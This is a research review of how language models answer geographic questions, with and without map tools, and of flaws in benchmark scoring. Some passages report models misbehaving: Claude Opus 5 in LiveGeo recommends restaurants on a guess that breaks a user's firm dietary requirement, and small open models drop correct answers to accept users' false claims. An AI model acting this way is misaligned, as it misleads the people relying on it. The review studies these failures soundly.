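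Checking the journey times against the deadline takes only addition. If the journeys take three and four minutes, the total including the meeting is 27 minutes and the answer is yes, but if they take four and five minutes, the total is 29 and the answer is no. A model that leaves out the meeting will say yes in both cases. The routing engine's time may also leave out parking and the walk from the car, which matter when the margin is a minute.

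Finally, the model can still make mistakes when it reports what it found. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), a review of AI agents for crisis response, breaks down the errors of one agent that used map tools. Poor data from the map services caused 45.6% of them, and search results that didn't match the request caused 33.8%. Another 10.3% were wrong answers after every operation had run correctly. None came from the agent's plan of which operations to run.

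### How well models use map tools

Dihan and colleagues asked the same 300 multiple-choice questions in two ways. In one, the prompt included the relevant text from Google Maps, and in the other the model had to fetch the information through five map tools. These are the percentages correct for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model with tools, and for people:

| Question | Text supplied | Map tools | People |
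|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about one place | 73 | 69 | 92 |
| What is nearby | 73 | 55 | 90 |
| Routes | 76 | 65 | 82 |
| Trips with several stops | 49 | 72 | 88 |
| Questions with no answer in the data | 40 | 55 | 65 |
| All | 66 | 64 | 87 |

Most models' scores fell further than Claude's when they had to fetch the facts themselves. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 66% to 43%, and GPT-4o from 63% to 49%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the test did separate the benefit of supplied facts from the benefit of a calculator. When Dihan and colleagues added a calculator to the supplied text, Claude's score on 47 questions about straight-line distance rose from 51% to 85%, and GPT-4o-mini's score on 24 questions about compass directions rose from 29% to 92%. Without the calculator, both models had the coordinates but made mistakes in the calculations,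 as HERE would predict.

*MobilityBench* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first released in February, revised in June) tests models on real requests, which are less tidy than multiple-choice questions. It uses anonymised voice requests to Amap, a large Chinese map service owned by Alibaba, where most of the researchers work. These include deadline questions, such as whether someone who leaves at six can reach a concert by seven. Live traffic changes, so the researchers recorded the service's responses and replayed them during the test to give every model the same problem. If a model sent a query that had not been recorded, the system looked for a close match and counted a failure if it found none.

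Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the 11 models tested, fully satisfied 69.1% of the 7,098 requests. It produced a finished answer to 84.4%, so about half of its failures were requests it never completed. Nearly all its tool calls were in the correct format, but on average it chose only 75% of the tools the reference solution needed.

Model size made little difference. When the models had to plan all their steps before starting, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 59.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 59.8%. This suggests that the replayed service or the grading may have limited the scores as much as the models did. Song and colleagues also barred the models from asking the user what a request meant, which a real assistant could do.

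Two benchmarks from November 2026 seem to contradict each other on how well models do with map tools. In one, Choudhary and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna answered 3.1% of questions about West Lafayette correctly from memory and 99.3% with their map tools. Other models scored between 92.2% and 100% with the same tools. In the other, LiveGeo, Zhou and colleagues gave the models 31 tools and up to 200 steps per task, but the best score on planning a journey was 31.4%, by GPT-5.6 Sol.

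Much of the gap arises because the benchmarks define success differently. Choudhary and colleagues built a tool for each operation in their questions and drew both the tools and the answer key from the same kind of map data. They showed that current models can choose and combine well-designed tools, but the score would be just as high if the map were wrong. With two rival toolsets, accuracy dropped on routes and on searches for several places, most sharply when the model had to improvise an operation that the toolset lacked.

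To pass a journey task in LiveGeo, a model must correctly judge whether the trip is possible and meet at least five of seven criteria, counting that judgment as one. The other six cover a connected route, the required stops in order, permitted kinds of transport, time, walking distance and the number of tool calls. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged 97.1% of the trips correctly but passed only 19.4% of the tasks, because it seldom submitted a valid route. A traveller who only wants to know whether the trip is possible would care about the 97.1%, but a yes-or-no question is much easier to get right by luck.

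Models also fail in LiveGeo for reasons other than grading. Zhou and colleagues used two AI models to propose and review a main cause for each failure, then had human reviewers check the results. In 37.3% of failures with fixed conditions, the main cause was a claim that the evidence didn't support. In one case, a user looking for dinner near Kabukicho in Tokyo insisted on gluten-free food. When Claude Opus 5 searched for it and found nothing, it looked for Italian, French and other Western restaurants on the grounds that they often cater for special diets. It then recommended a hotel and told the user to phone and check. The map service had worked correctly, but the model relied on a guess to meet a firm requirement.

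### When conditions change

Current information is the strongest reason to use a map service, but the model has to query the service at the right time. Zhou and colleagues changed the conditions partway through 149 tasks by closing a restaurant, delaying traffic or altering what the user wanted. Average success fell from 19.1% to 5.7%, and to 4.0% when unrelated events were happening as well. Depending on the model, 72% to 95% of queries came in the first third of the time available, so models often gathered information early and never rechecked it.

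These scores exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a model also had to copy the notice of each relevant change word for word, and a paraphrase counted as a failure. Journey planning scores fell less than those for most tasks, by 4.8 percentage points with only the relevant changes and 9.7 with the unrelated ones added. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the results of ordinary route requests already reflect traffic delays, whereas a model won't notice that a restaurant has closed unless it checks.

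### Defending the map against the user

A system can avoid most of these mistakes by doing all the map work before passing the question to the model. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* tests this approach. A program finds everything within a set walking distance of a point, measured along the streets, then computes totals such as the number of residents, shops and schools. The model receives a short summary of these totals and only has to interpret them.

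The test covered one point each in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi, with 16 set-ups of small open models and ten runs of each. Every conversation had two straightforward questions, then one containing a false claim. In Chicago, the summary listed four convenience stores and no supermarket within 800 metres, and the user then praised the area for its easy supermarket access. Llama 3.1 8B had already stated twice that there were no supermarkets, yet it accepted the false claim in eight of ten runs.

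Resistance to false claims depended much more on the model's family and generation than on its size. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from March 2025 scored 4 out of 30, while the Gemma 4 of the same size from June 2026 scored about 23. More plausible false claims were also harder to reject. Across all the models, resistance was 65% of the maximum in Chicago but only 14% in Hanoi, where the user said that hardly anyone lived in a busy tourist district. The summary gave the district's population as 7,131, at more than 40,000 people per square kilometre.

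None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and all ran in a compressed form, so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. There is still a risk that better map data can't remove. If a traveller confidently says that the station is a five-minute walk away, the model may abandon its correct answer of 20 minutes.

### Offline use, delay and privacy

Truong and colleagues give practical reasons for testing models without tools, and these are also reasons against depending on an outside service. A hiker may have no signal, a driver may need an answer before the next turning, and someone looking for a clinic may not want to tell a map company.

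A map query doesn't always require a connection, however, because a device can store an extract of OpenStreetMap and run a routing engine on it. The West Lafayette tools already work from a database of this kind. The pipeline in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval* runs its models on a single ordinary graphics card, so users don't have to send their conversations to an AI company. It still downloads the map data around the chosen point when the user clicks, which reveals the location to whoever runs the map server. Storing the data in advance would prevent this. Live traffic still requires a connection and a service that learns at least roughly where the user is going.

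The delay depends on how many steps the question takes. Choudhary and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna took 0.2 seconds longer with the tools, used 7.7 times as many tokens and cost 2.2 times as much. Harder requests take longer. In LiveGeo's changing conditions, Gemini 3.7 Flash made about 26 queries per task. Song and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the answer raised scores by up to six percentage points, but they judged the delay hard to accept in a live service.

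### Knowing when to ask and when to doubt

A map tool helps only if the model uses it. When Mapbox let GPT-5.5 decide whether to search the web for travel times, it searched in only a third of the runs and answered the rest from memory. A developer can instruct the model to answer location questions only from map tools, as Mapbox's sample code does. That works for direct questions such as "How long is the drive to the airport?" but is less reliable when geography is only part of a request. Someone who asks for help with a wedding schedule may not mention that the church and the reception are on opposite sides of a river, and without some knowledge of the place, the model would have no cue to check the travel time.

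Access to tools can also make a model answer when it shouldn't. Dihan and colleagues included 20 questions that the map data couldn't answer, such as which road between two districts of Warsaw avoids flooding in heavy rain. *Trust Before Autonomy* notes that 7 of the 11 models did worse on these with map tools than with supplied text. With only 20 questions, each one changes a model's score by five percentage points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

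Some geographic knowledge also helps a model catch absurd results. If a search puts the Cape Town restaurant in another country, even a model with very rough geographic knowledge should catch the error. If the search returns a similarly named restaurant a kilometre away, the error is much harder to catch, because the route and travel time will both look reasonable. Models' geographic knowledge is weakest at this scale. When Choudhary and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash to locate places in four American cities without tools, the errors ranged from hundreds of metres to several kilometres.

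Ordinary software can check part of a model's answer without using a map. It can reject a route that is shorter than the straight line between its ends, or a walk that averages 12 km/h. These checks wouldn't detect a wrong restaurant, but the traveller might notice the mistake if the answer included the address.

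## What a good score on five everyday questions shows

When Quan and colleagues tested 11 models on STARK in the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had a reported error of 0.000 on all five kinds of everyday question, and GPT-4o, then a year old, had 0.000 on four. The case for map services would be weaker if models could already answer such questions from memory. These scores are less convincing evidence of this than they first appear, because an error of 0.000 on this benchmark can hide several wrong answers and some of the questions take almost no geography to answer.

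### The test and the models

STARK has 26 tasks in three tiers. The lower two tiers are mostly about sensors and abstract geometry, such as finding an object on a ten-by-ten grid from four distance readings. Knowledge of real places matters only in the third tier, which contains the five everyday tasks and two about where a simulated resident of Los Angeles will go next.

The answer to each everyday question is 1 for yes or 0 for no. A direction question, for example, names two landmarks and one of eight compass directions, and asks whether that direction is the most accurate. Quan and colleagues balanced the yes and no answers, so a model that guesses should get about 50%.

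Three of the models, OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and o3-mini, were reasoning models. The other eight were OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek's chat model, Meta's Llama 4 and Llama 3 8B, and Mistral 7B. All of them answered directly, after being told not to use code or tools. Five also answered by writing Python programs, which could use mathematics and geometry libraries but had no map.

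The full benchmark has 14,552 questions. To save money, Quan and colleagues used only 1,315 of them. Running o3 once on this subset still cost $418.50, compared with 27 cents for Llama 3 8B. The published error rates imply that each everyday task had only about 25 questions.

### What an error of zero means

Quan and colleagues sorted the answers by size of error and dropped a share at each end before averaging the rest. This makes sense for numerical estimates, because one absurd answer can dominate an average. In one of their examples, a program placed a gunshot more than 12,000 kilometres outside a ten-kilometre square.

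On a yes-or-no question, though, the error is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Trimming the largest errors therefore removes wrong answers, and if a model made only a few mistakes, it removes all of them.

The paper describes trimming 10% of answers at each end in general and 25% in the comparison between direct answers and code. Neither figure fits the published results, but trimming 20% at each end does. The following is a reconstruction from those results, not a description of the evaluation code.

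Suppose a task has 25 questions and five answers go at each end, leaving 15. A model with w wrong answers, where w is between 5 and 20, then has a reported error of

(w − 5) / 15.

GPT-4o's reported error on landmark direction was 0.200, or 3/15, so it got 8 of the 25 questions wrong. A model with five or fewer wrong answers has a reported error of 0.000.

The results with code offer a way to check this, because the paper also gives them in what looks like untrimmed form. Trimming those figures by the same rule and subtracting the direct error should reproduce the changes that Quan and colleagues report. For landmark direction it does so for all five models:

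| Model | Direct error, as reported | Wrong with code | Code error after dropping five at each end | Difference, in points | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.200 | 9 of 25 | 0.267 | +6.67 | +6.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.200 | 10 of 25 | 0.333 | +13.33 | +13.33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.333 | 5 of 24 | 0.000 | −33.33 | −33.33 |
| DeepSeek | 0.333 | 7 of 25 | 0.133 | −20.00 | −20.00 |
| o3-mini | 0.133 | 5 of 25 | 0.000 | −13.33 | −13.33 |

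The paper labels these changes as relative percentages, but on the yes-or-no tasks they are differences in percentage points. For example, a rise from 0.200 to 0.267, which the paper labels as 6.67%, is a relative increase of about a third.

This match isn't quite enough to show that answers were trimmed, since the direct errors would look the same if each model had answered only 15 questions and none had been dropped. STARK's questions about time intervals rule that out. They cover Allen's 13 relations with nine questions each, and Quan and colleagues report the errors for each relation. GPT-4o got five of nine wrong on one relation, three of nine on another and none on the rest. That makes 8 wrong out of 117, or 0.068, but its reported overall error is 0.062. Dropping the two best and two worst answers for every relation leaves 4 wrong out of 65, which is 0.062. The same calculation gives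 the reported error for each of the other nine models with a breakdown by relation. Dropping two of nine answers at each end is, after rounding, the same one-fifth trim as dropping five of 25.

The data and evaluation code are public, so anyone can confirm or correct this. Until someone does, a fair conversion for a reported error above zero is

share wrong = 0.2 + 0.6 × reported error,

and a reported error of 0.000 means only that the model got at most 20% wrong. Applied to the direct answers, the conversion gives these percentages of wrong answers:

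| Model | Direction | Amenity | Passing a place | Deadline | Stretch of road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0–20 | 24 | 0–20 | 0–20 | 0–20 |
| o4-mini | 0–20 | 0–20 | 0–20 | 0–20 | 0–20 |
| o3-mini | 28 | 0–20 | 0–20 | 0–20 | 0–20 |
| GPT-4.5 | 32 | 24 | 0–20 | 0–20 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32 | 0–20 | 0–20 | 0–20 | 0–20 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 0–20 | 0–20 | 0–20 | 0–20 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 24 | 0–20 | 0–20 | 0–20 |
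| Llama 4 | 0–20 | 52 | 0–20 | 0–20 | 28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40 | 56 | 0–20 | 0–20 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60 | 48 | 0–20 | 0–20 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 56 | 32 | 24 | 36 | 35 |

(The last column seems to come from 50 answers per model instead of 25, with ten dropped at each end.)

Samples this small can't support fine comparisons. GPT-4o gave 17 right answers out of 25 on direction, but someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 19. They would get 20 or more right, where 20 is the worst result still reported as zero, only about once in 490 attempts. The zeros are therefore evidence of something more than guessing, but they don't show that every answer was right.

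Guessing also raises scores on yes-or-no questions. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/2 on average, so k is about twice the score minus one. By this formula, GPT-4o could answer 36% of the direction questions without guessing, and a model that scored 80% could answer 60%. Few models split so neatly between answering and random guessing, but k is a better first estimate of what a model can answer than the raw score.

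### North-west of the Statue of Liberty

The Empire State Building lies north-east of the Statue of Liberty, at a bearing of about 37 degrees, so the "north-west" in the question is wrong. To calculate the bearing from coordinates, a model starts from differences of 0.0592 degrees of latitude and 0.0588 degrees of longitude. It then has to multiply the longitude difference by about 0.758, because degrees of longitude get shorter away from the equator.

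A model could make a serious mistake in this calculation and still answer correctly. If it did not account for degrees of longitude getting shorter toward the poles, it would get a bearing of 45 degrees, which is still north-east.

The yes-or-no form makes the question even easier. To name the right sector, a model has to place the Empire State Building to within about two kilometres. To reject "north-west", it only has to avoid placing the building in that sector, whose nearest point is about seven kilometres from the building's true location, across the Hudson in Jersey City. A reader of guidebooks could reject "north-west" without a map, knowing only that the Statue of Liberty is in the harbour south of Manhattan and close to the New Jersey shore.

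A model whose only information is whether the second landmark is north or south of the first would have an expected score of 71%, or about seven wrong answers in 25, if each false direction is a random pick from the seven wrong ones. The model answers yes unless the direction contradicts that information. It accepts every true direction and rejects three of the seven false ones (south, south-east and south-west, if the second landmark is to the north), so its expected score is 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/7.

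If the model can also distinguish east from west, it can reject five of the seven and score 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/7, or 86%. It would get three or four answers in 25 wrong, and its reported error on STARK would be 0.000.

So o3, o4-mini and Llama 4 made no mistakes, but a model that can't tell north from north-east could do the same. The larger GPT models and o3-mini made seven or eight mistakes, about as many as a model would make if it could only tell north from south. They may well have known more about some pairs and less about others. We can't tell from the scores which is true, and 25 questions about a few famous places would be too few even with better scoring.

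The wording is also slightly ambiguous. "The relationship between A and B is north-west of" most naturally means that A is north-west of B, but a model might take it as the direction from A to B. This makes no difference for the statue and the Empire State Building, but when the proposed direction is correct under one reading, the other reading changes the answer from yes to no. A model that always reversed the direction would miss every question whose answer is yes, about half the set. The better models made too few mistakes to have done this, but occasional misreadings could account for some of their errors.

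### A hospital by the pier

There is no hospital within 200 metres of Santa Monica Pier. The nearest large ones are about two kilometres inland or further. A model could answer using information about where those hospitals are. It could also infer the answer without their locations, since hospitals are rare, 200 metres is a short distance, and much of the area around a pier is beach and sea.

The strength of this shortcut depends on the amenity and the distance. If a kind of amenity is scattered at random with density d per square kilometre, the chance of finding at least one within r kilometres of a point is

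1 − e^(−dπr²).

With one hospital for every ten square kilometres, the chance of one within 200 metres is about 1%, and within two kilometres about 72%. With 20 cafés per square kilometre, the chance of a café within 200 metres is 92%. These densities are only illustrations, and real amenities cluster, but answering yes for cafés, and no for hospitals unless the radius is large, would be a good rule in most cities.

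A rule based only on the kind of amenity and the distance can beat chance even if the whole task has equal numbers of yes and no answers. The rule fails only if the answers are balanced for each combination of amenity and distance, so that "yes" is correct for half the questions about a hospital within 200 metres.

The scores give some reason to think that the rule didn't help models much on STARK. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 did no better than guessing, although either could surely have worked out that cafés are more common than hospitals. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got at least 80% right. The more capable models' scores differed more on this task than on any other everyday task, as one would expect if it required specific knowledge that some of them lacked. It was also the only everyday task on which o3 had a reported error above zero. o3 got six answers wrong, so the paper's statement that it led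 on every task isn't quite right.

### A route, a deadline and an accident

For the question about passing San Francisco International Airport, the model is given the full list of directions. They run along Lombard, Leavenworth, Chestnut and Larkin Streets, back onto Lombard, and then to Highway 101 and the Golden Gate Bridge. The directions don't mention the airport, so a program with no information about airports could answer correctly by searching the text for the airport's name and answering no when it found nothing.

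Someone who ignored the directions would also do well. The bridge is less than six kilometres west of Lombard Street and the airport is about 20 kilometres south, so no sensible route between the bridge and Lombard Street goes near the airport.

The same directions could support much harder questions. The driver takes exit 442 towards Alexander Avenue, makes a sharp left and joins Highway 101 southbound. That exit is at the far end of the bridge, so the route crosses the whole bridge, turns round and comes back to "arrive" on it. Working this out from the text requires knowledge of where the exit is. The route also runs close to the Palace of Fine Arts, which the directions do not mention, so judging whether the route passes it depends on knowing the streets.

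Ten of the 11 models had zero reported error on this task, and Mistral 7B got about six questions wrong. Even Llama 3 8B, which did no better than guessing on directions and amenities, got at least 80% right. If the other questions resemble the published example, text matching explains that pattern better than detailed knowledge of San Francisco's streets.

The deadline question requires more knowledge of geography. The car can cover 11.2 kilometres in the time allowed, which is barely more than the straight-line distance from the airport to the pier, so almost any bend in the road makes the driver late. City routes are commonly 20% to 40% longer than the straight line, which would make this drive 13 to 16 kilometres long and 17 to 20 minutes by car.

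A model can answer this from the distance between two famous places and the fact that roads bend, without knowing any of the roads. Its estimate of the distance must be fairly accurate. If it put the airport and the pier nine kilometres apart, the same allowance would give a drive of 10.8 to 12.6 kilometres, and that range would not settle the answer. A model might also answer solely from training text that says the drive usually takes 20 minutes or more.

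All the models except Mistral 7B had a reported error of zero on the deadline questions. They may have known the distances. But most deadlines may have been either easy or impossible to meet, or the models could have guessed the answers from the number of minutes alone. For instance, if the questions with the answer "no" tend to allow fewer minutes than those with the answer "yes", a model can score well by rejecting every short deadline.

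The accident question, as published, can be answered without knowing any geography, because the accident had ended three minutes before the drive began. Replacing Fisherman's Wharf and the bridge with two invented places wouldn't change the answer.

Even if the accident had happened during the drive, the model would have needed little geography to answer. The stretch in the question runs from Bay Street, near Fisherman's Wharf, to a point on Highway 101 in the Presidio, close to the bridge. That is most of the trip, so a driver on the road at the time would probably have been in that stretch. A better question would use a short stretch and a brief accident, so that the model had to work out where the car was at, say, 10:12.

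Answering yes is also reasonable, because a crash that ended three minutes before the driver left would often leave damaged cars and a queue. A model that counted seeing this aftermath as witnessing the accident would lose the point over the meaning of "witness", not over an error about San Francisco.

### Adding code without adding a map

Five models answered the same kinds of question by writing Python. Their errors with code appear without trimming, so they are easier to read than the direct results. These are the percentages wrong:

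| Question | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 36 | 40 | 21 | 28 | 20 |
| Amenity | 52 | 44 | 76 | 72 | 24 |
| Passing a place | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 20 |
| Deadline | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Stretch of road | 56 | 28 | 24 | 20 | 20 |

Code made every model worse at the amenity questions. GPT-4o went from at most 5 wrong answers out of 25 to 13, and DeepSeek went from 6 to 18. o3-mini may have gotten only one more question wrong.

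The likely reason is that a program needs numbers to compute an answer. Under the instructions, the model had to write a function that took no input and returned the answer, so the function had to contain every fact it used. To check whether a hospital is within 200 metres of the pier, the model had to write coordinates for both from memory, with errors well below 200 metres. Choudhary and colleagues found that much newer models misplace things by hundreds of metres or more. A model may have a correct general impression that no hospital is near the pier and still write coordinates that place one there.

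Missing map data can't be the whole explanation. A program that found no hospital in its short list would answer no, which should be right about half the time on a balanced set, yet GPT-4o mini got 19 of 25 questions wrong and DeepSeek got 18 wrong. GPT-4o's error rate also rose from at most 20% to 56% on the accident questions. If those questions resemble the published example, a one-line program can answer them by comparing the times. The coding instructions were the same for the whole benchmark and referred to "signal processing tasks", so some of the drop in accuracy may have come from forcing everyday questions into an unsuitable form.

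Code seems to have helped a little with directions, where the calculation is harder and two kilometres of error may not matter. GPT-4o mini went from ten wrong answers to five, DeepSeek from ten to seven and o3-mini from seven to five, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did slightly worse. On questions about passing a place, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek made no mistakes, again without a map. That would be impressive if the models had to know the route, but not if they only had to find a name in a list of directions.

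### Model size, and newer models

Quan and colleagues conclude that small reasoning models, o3-mini in particular, are weaker on tasks that need knowledge of the world. The results support this for one task, predicting which place a simulated resident will visit next. By the same reconstruction, o3-mini got 8 of 25 wrong and o4-mini got 6 wrong, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 and DeepSeek each got at most 5 wrong. Quan and colleagues also cite intent prediction, which involves predicting what the resident is likely to do, but o3-mini did at least as well on that task as every model without reasoning training.

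Neither task tests much geography. The prompt supplies the coordinates of nine locations and several days of the resident's movements, so the model mainly has to spot habits and allow for things like a basketball game or bad weather. On the five everyday tasks, o4-mini had no reported errors, while o3-mini did worse than Llama 4 but better than GPT-4.5 on directions.

There is also little evidence that size explains the difference. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models. Quan and colleagues guessed that o3 was about ten times larger than o3-mini because it cost about ten times as much to run. But the cost of o3 fell by 80% in June 2025, according to NESL's *STARK Benchmark*, the project page of the UCLA laboratory behind the test. After that, o3 cost only 1.7 times as much as o3-mini on the full set of questions, although the model was presumably no smaller than before.

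Quan and colleagues presented the conference version of the paper at NeurIPS 2025, and it covers the same 11 models. NESL has released both the full question set and the smaller subset. It lists the cost of running the full set on nine models, but not their scores. Nobody seems to have published STARK results for the models of 2026. The full set has about eleven times as many questions as the subset, so running it on current models would make the results less uncertain as well as more up to date.

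Results from other tests show how dated these models are. Snorkel AI's *snorkel spatial* is a set of reasoning problems on an invented two-dimensional grid, so knowledge of real places doesn't help. GPT-5.4 scored 99%, o3 77%, o3-mini 38% and GPT-4.1 15%. GPT-5.4 therefore made almost no errors on the kind of reasoning that most of the 2025 models failed at. The ranking also differs from STARK's, since o4-mini had no reported errors on the everyday questions but scored only 15% on the grid.

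Better reasoning doesn't supply missing facts, though. GPT-6 Luna, a model from late 2026, answered only 3.1% of Choudhary and colleagues' questions about West Lafayette from memory. An older, weaker model could score over 80% on STARK because the questions there are yes-or-no and mostly about places that millions of people have written about.

### Separating geography from shortcuts

The wide differences between the models' scores on amenities suggest that, of the five tasks, this one depends most on knowing real places. The directions task also depends on that knowledge, but a model can score high with only a very rough idea of the layout. The deadlines task requires knowing the distance between two places, except where the numbers in the question give the answer away. Judging by the published examples, a model can pass the route task by reading the directions and the accident task by comparing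 times.

One example per task is weak evidence about the other examples, but a tester could measure the shortcuts directly by replacing the real names with invented ones. Knowledge of real places would then be no help, so every model should fall to 50% on a balanced set. If a model still gets 80% of the deadlines right, it is working out the answers from the numbers. For the route task, the tester can remove the directions and keep the names to see how often a model can answer from the start, the destination and the landmark alone.

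The score with invented names then replaces 50% as the baseline, as Garg proposed for probes. If a model gets 92% of the deadlines right with real names and 80% with invented ones, knowledge of the places accounts for at most (92 − 80)/(100 − 80), or 60%, of the gap between the shortcut's score and a perfect score. With a baseline of 50%, the model would seem to close 84% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

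Harder false statements would help too. For directions, the false option could always be the sector next to the true one, so a model that knows only the quadrant would have to guess more often. For amenities, each question whose answer is yes could be paired with one whose answer is no, with the same amenity and distance but a different landmark. The model would get credit only for answering both correctly, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time.

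It is simpler still to drop the yes-or-no form and ask which of the eight directions is right. A guesser would then score 12.5%, and a model that can only tell north-east from north-west could no longer pass by rejecting Jersey City.

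## Which way one landmark lies from another

Reno is west of San Diego, but most people assume it is east because Reno is in Nevada, San Diego is in California, and Nevada lies east of California. Reno's longitude is about 119.8° west and San Diego's is about 117.2° west, which puts Reno roughly 240 kilometres farther west. California slants so far to the south-east that San Diego is almost due south of the middle of Nevada.

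Someone who makes this mistake hasn't compared accurate positions for the two cities and has probably reasoned from their states instead. The question is therefore useful for testing language models, which might work out a direction from the locations of two places or might repeat an association between the places and their regions.

### Judging by the larger region

In *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, Stevens and Coupe (1978) ran three experiments on errors of this kind. Participants showed the direction from one city to another by drawing a line on a circle with north at the top. Stevens and Coupe proposed that people store the direction between two places only if both belong to the same larger unit, such as a state. For places in different states, people infer it from the direction between the states. Participants who had learned invented maps made the same errors, so a common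 misconception about Nevada isn't the only cause.

Tversky (1992), in *Distortions in Cognitive Maps*, describes a timing experiment that supports this explanation. Participants judged statements about which of two cities in North Dakota and Minnesota was further east. They took longer when two cities in the same state were closer together, as one would expect if they were comparing positions. Answers were quick when the cities were in different states, whatever the distance.

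Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, put the Reno question and 13 others to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. They asked for the "intercardinal" direction from one city to another, meaning north-east, south-east, south-west or north-west, and told the models to give nothing but the direction. Each model answered each question ten times, in a new conversation every time. For seven of the questions, Fulman and colleagues expected the larger regions to suggest a wrong answer. These are the numbers of right answers out of ten on some of the questions:

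| From and to | Answer key | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 | Usual wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego to Reno | North-west | 8 | 2 | 0 | North-east |
| Memphis to Milwaukee | North-east | 0 | 10 | 0 | North-west |
| Tijuana to San Antonio | South-east | 3 | 1 | 0 | North-east |
| Portland, Oregon, to Toronto | South-east | 0 | 0 | 0 | North-east |
| Rome to Philadelphia | South-west | 0 | 0 | 0 | North-west |
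| New York to Quito | South-west | 10 | 0 | 10 | South-east |

GPT-4 and Llama-2 made the same mistake about Reno that people make. GPT-3.5 mostly avoided it but failed every time on Memphis and Milwaukee, where the positions of the states are misleading in the same way. Wisconsin lies mostly north-west of Tennessee, but Milwaukee is north-east of Memphis, because Memphis is at the western end of Tennessee and Milwaukee is on the eastern edge of Wisconsin.

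On the seven questions with a suspected regional bias, GPT-3.5 scored 16%, GPT-4 33% and Llama-2 7%. On the other seven, they scored 86%, 86% and 89%. (The overall scores that Fulman and colleagues give, 47%, 55% and 45%, are slightly too low. Their table of results has 71, 83 and 67 right answers out of 140, or 51%, 59% and 48%.)

The regional explanation may account for more of the errors than the paper counted. The paper classed the Quito question as free of bias, but South America lies mostly south-east of North America, and south-east was GPT-4's usual answer. Similarly, most of the United States lies north-west of Cuba, and GPT-3.5 put Philadelphia north-west of Havana, though it is north-east.

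Three of the seven trap questions have a problem, though, because the answer key compares latitudes. It counts Philadelphia, at 40° north, as south of Rome, at 42°. But the shortest path over the globe from Rome to Philadelphia starts at a bearing of about 301 degrees, which is north-west, and only later curves south. The path from Monaco to Chicago also starts north-west, at about 305 degrees, and the one from Portland to Toronto starts slightly north of east, at 78 degrees. By this measure, the models' usual answers to these questions were right, although the key marks them wrong. Truong and colleagues use the same measure for bearings in GPSBench, where the direction from Vancouver to a point in southern Nigeria is north-east.

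If every wrong answer to those three questions was the usual one, GPT-4's score on the seven would rise from 33% to 76% under this measure. The three questions are therefore poor evidence of error, though the higher score wouldn't be evidence of skill, since the models had probably not worked out any paths over the globe. On the other four, where the two measures agree, GPT-4 got 23 of 40 answers right, GPT-3.5 got 11 and Llama-2 got 5. These results are still far below the models' scores on the questions without a suspected trap.

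Another possible explanation is that more of the trap questions had bearings close to a boundary between directions, where a small error in a city's position could make a right answer wrong. Reno's bearing from San Diego is about 343 degrees, only 17 degrees from due north, and under the eight-sector rule the right answer would be "north". Six of the seven trap questions have bearings within 22.5 degrees of due north, south, east or west, compared with four of the other seven. But all three models were right every time about New York's direction from Lisbon, even though New York is only two degrees of latitude north of Lisbon, so closeness to a boundary can't be the full explanation.

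The best evidence that the models did not work out directions from positions is that GPT-4 could give the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto and still get their relative direction wrong, as Fulman and colleagues found. The models were also told to give only the direction, so they could not write down two latitudes and compare them. The results therefore show how the models reached quick answers, and a model that works through the problem first may do better.

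This error had become less common by February 2026 but hadn't gone away. Truong and colleagues used a 22-question version of the set and reported 70% correct on questions with a regional trap and 50% on questions like the one about Rome and Philadelphia. Both scores rose to 100% when the prompt included coordinates, which suggests that the models could compare positions but often didn't without them. The answer key was still based on latitude, so the objection about paths over the globe also applies here.

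The score stayed at 0% with or without coordinates on two other kinds of question, which test for proximity bias and rotation bias. Rotation bias is the tendency to mentally straighten a tilted landscape. Tversky's example is San Francisco Bay, which runs from north-west to south-east. People imagine it running north to south, so they place Berkeley north-east of Stanford. Berkeley is actually north and slightly west of Stanford.

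### Reasoning with no real places

A wrong answer about Reno could mean that a model lacks the facts or that it can't reason about directions. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2024) separates the two with questions that involve no real places. One describes someone heading south on the east shore of a lake and asks where the lake is.

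To answer it:

1. Place the walker. The east shore is the eastern edge of the lake, so the walker is at that edge.
2. Find the water. From the eastern edge, the lake extends to the west.
3. Ignore the rest. The walker's heading doesn't change where the lake is.

The answer is west. It would be the same for any lake, so knowing geography doesn't help. It also stays the same in a second version of the question, where the walker turns round. If the lake is replaced with an island, the direction of the sea is east, because the sea is outside the shore instead of inside it.

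Cohn and Blackwell wrote six templates: the lake, the lake with a turn, a bandstand in the middle of a park, a road, the island, and the island with a turn. Each has eight compass directions for the side or shore, two headings, ten ways of travelling and six grammatical subjects ("I am", "she is" and so on). That makes 6 × 8 × 2 × 10 × 6 = 5,760 questions. There are eight possible answers, so guessing scores 12.5%.

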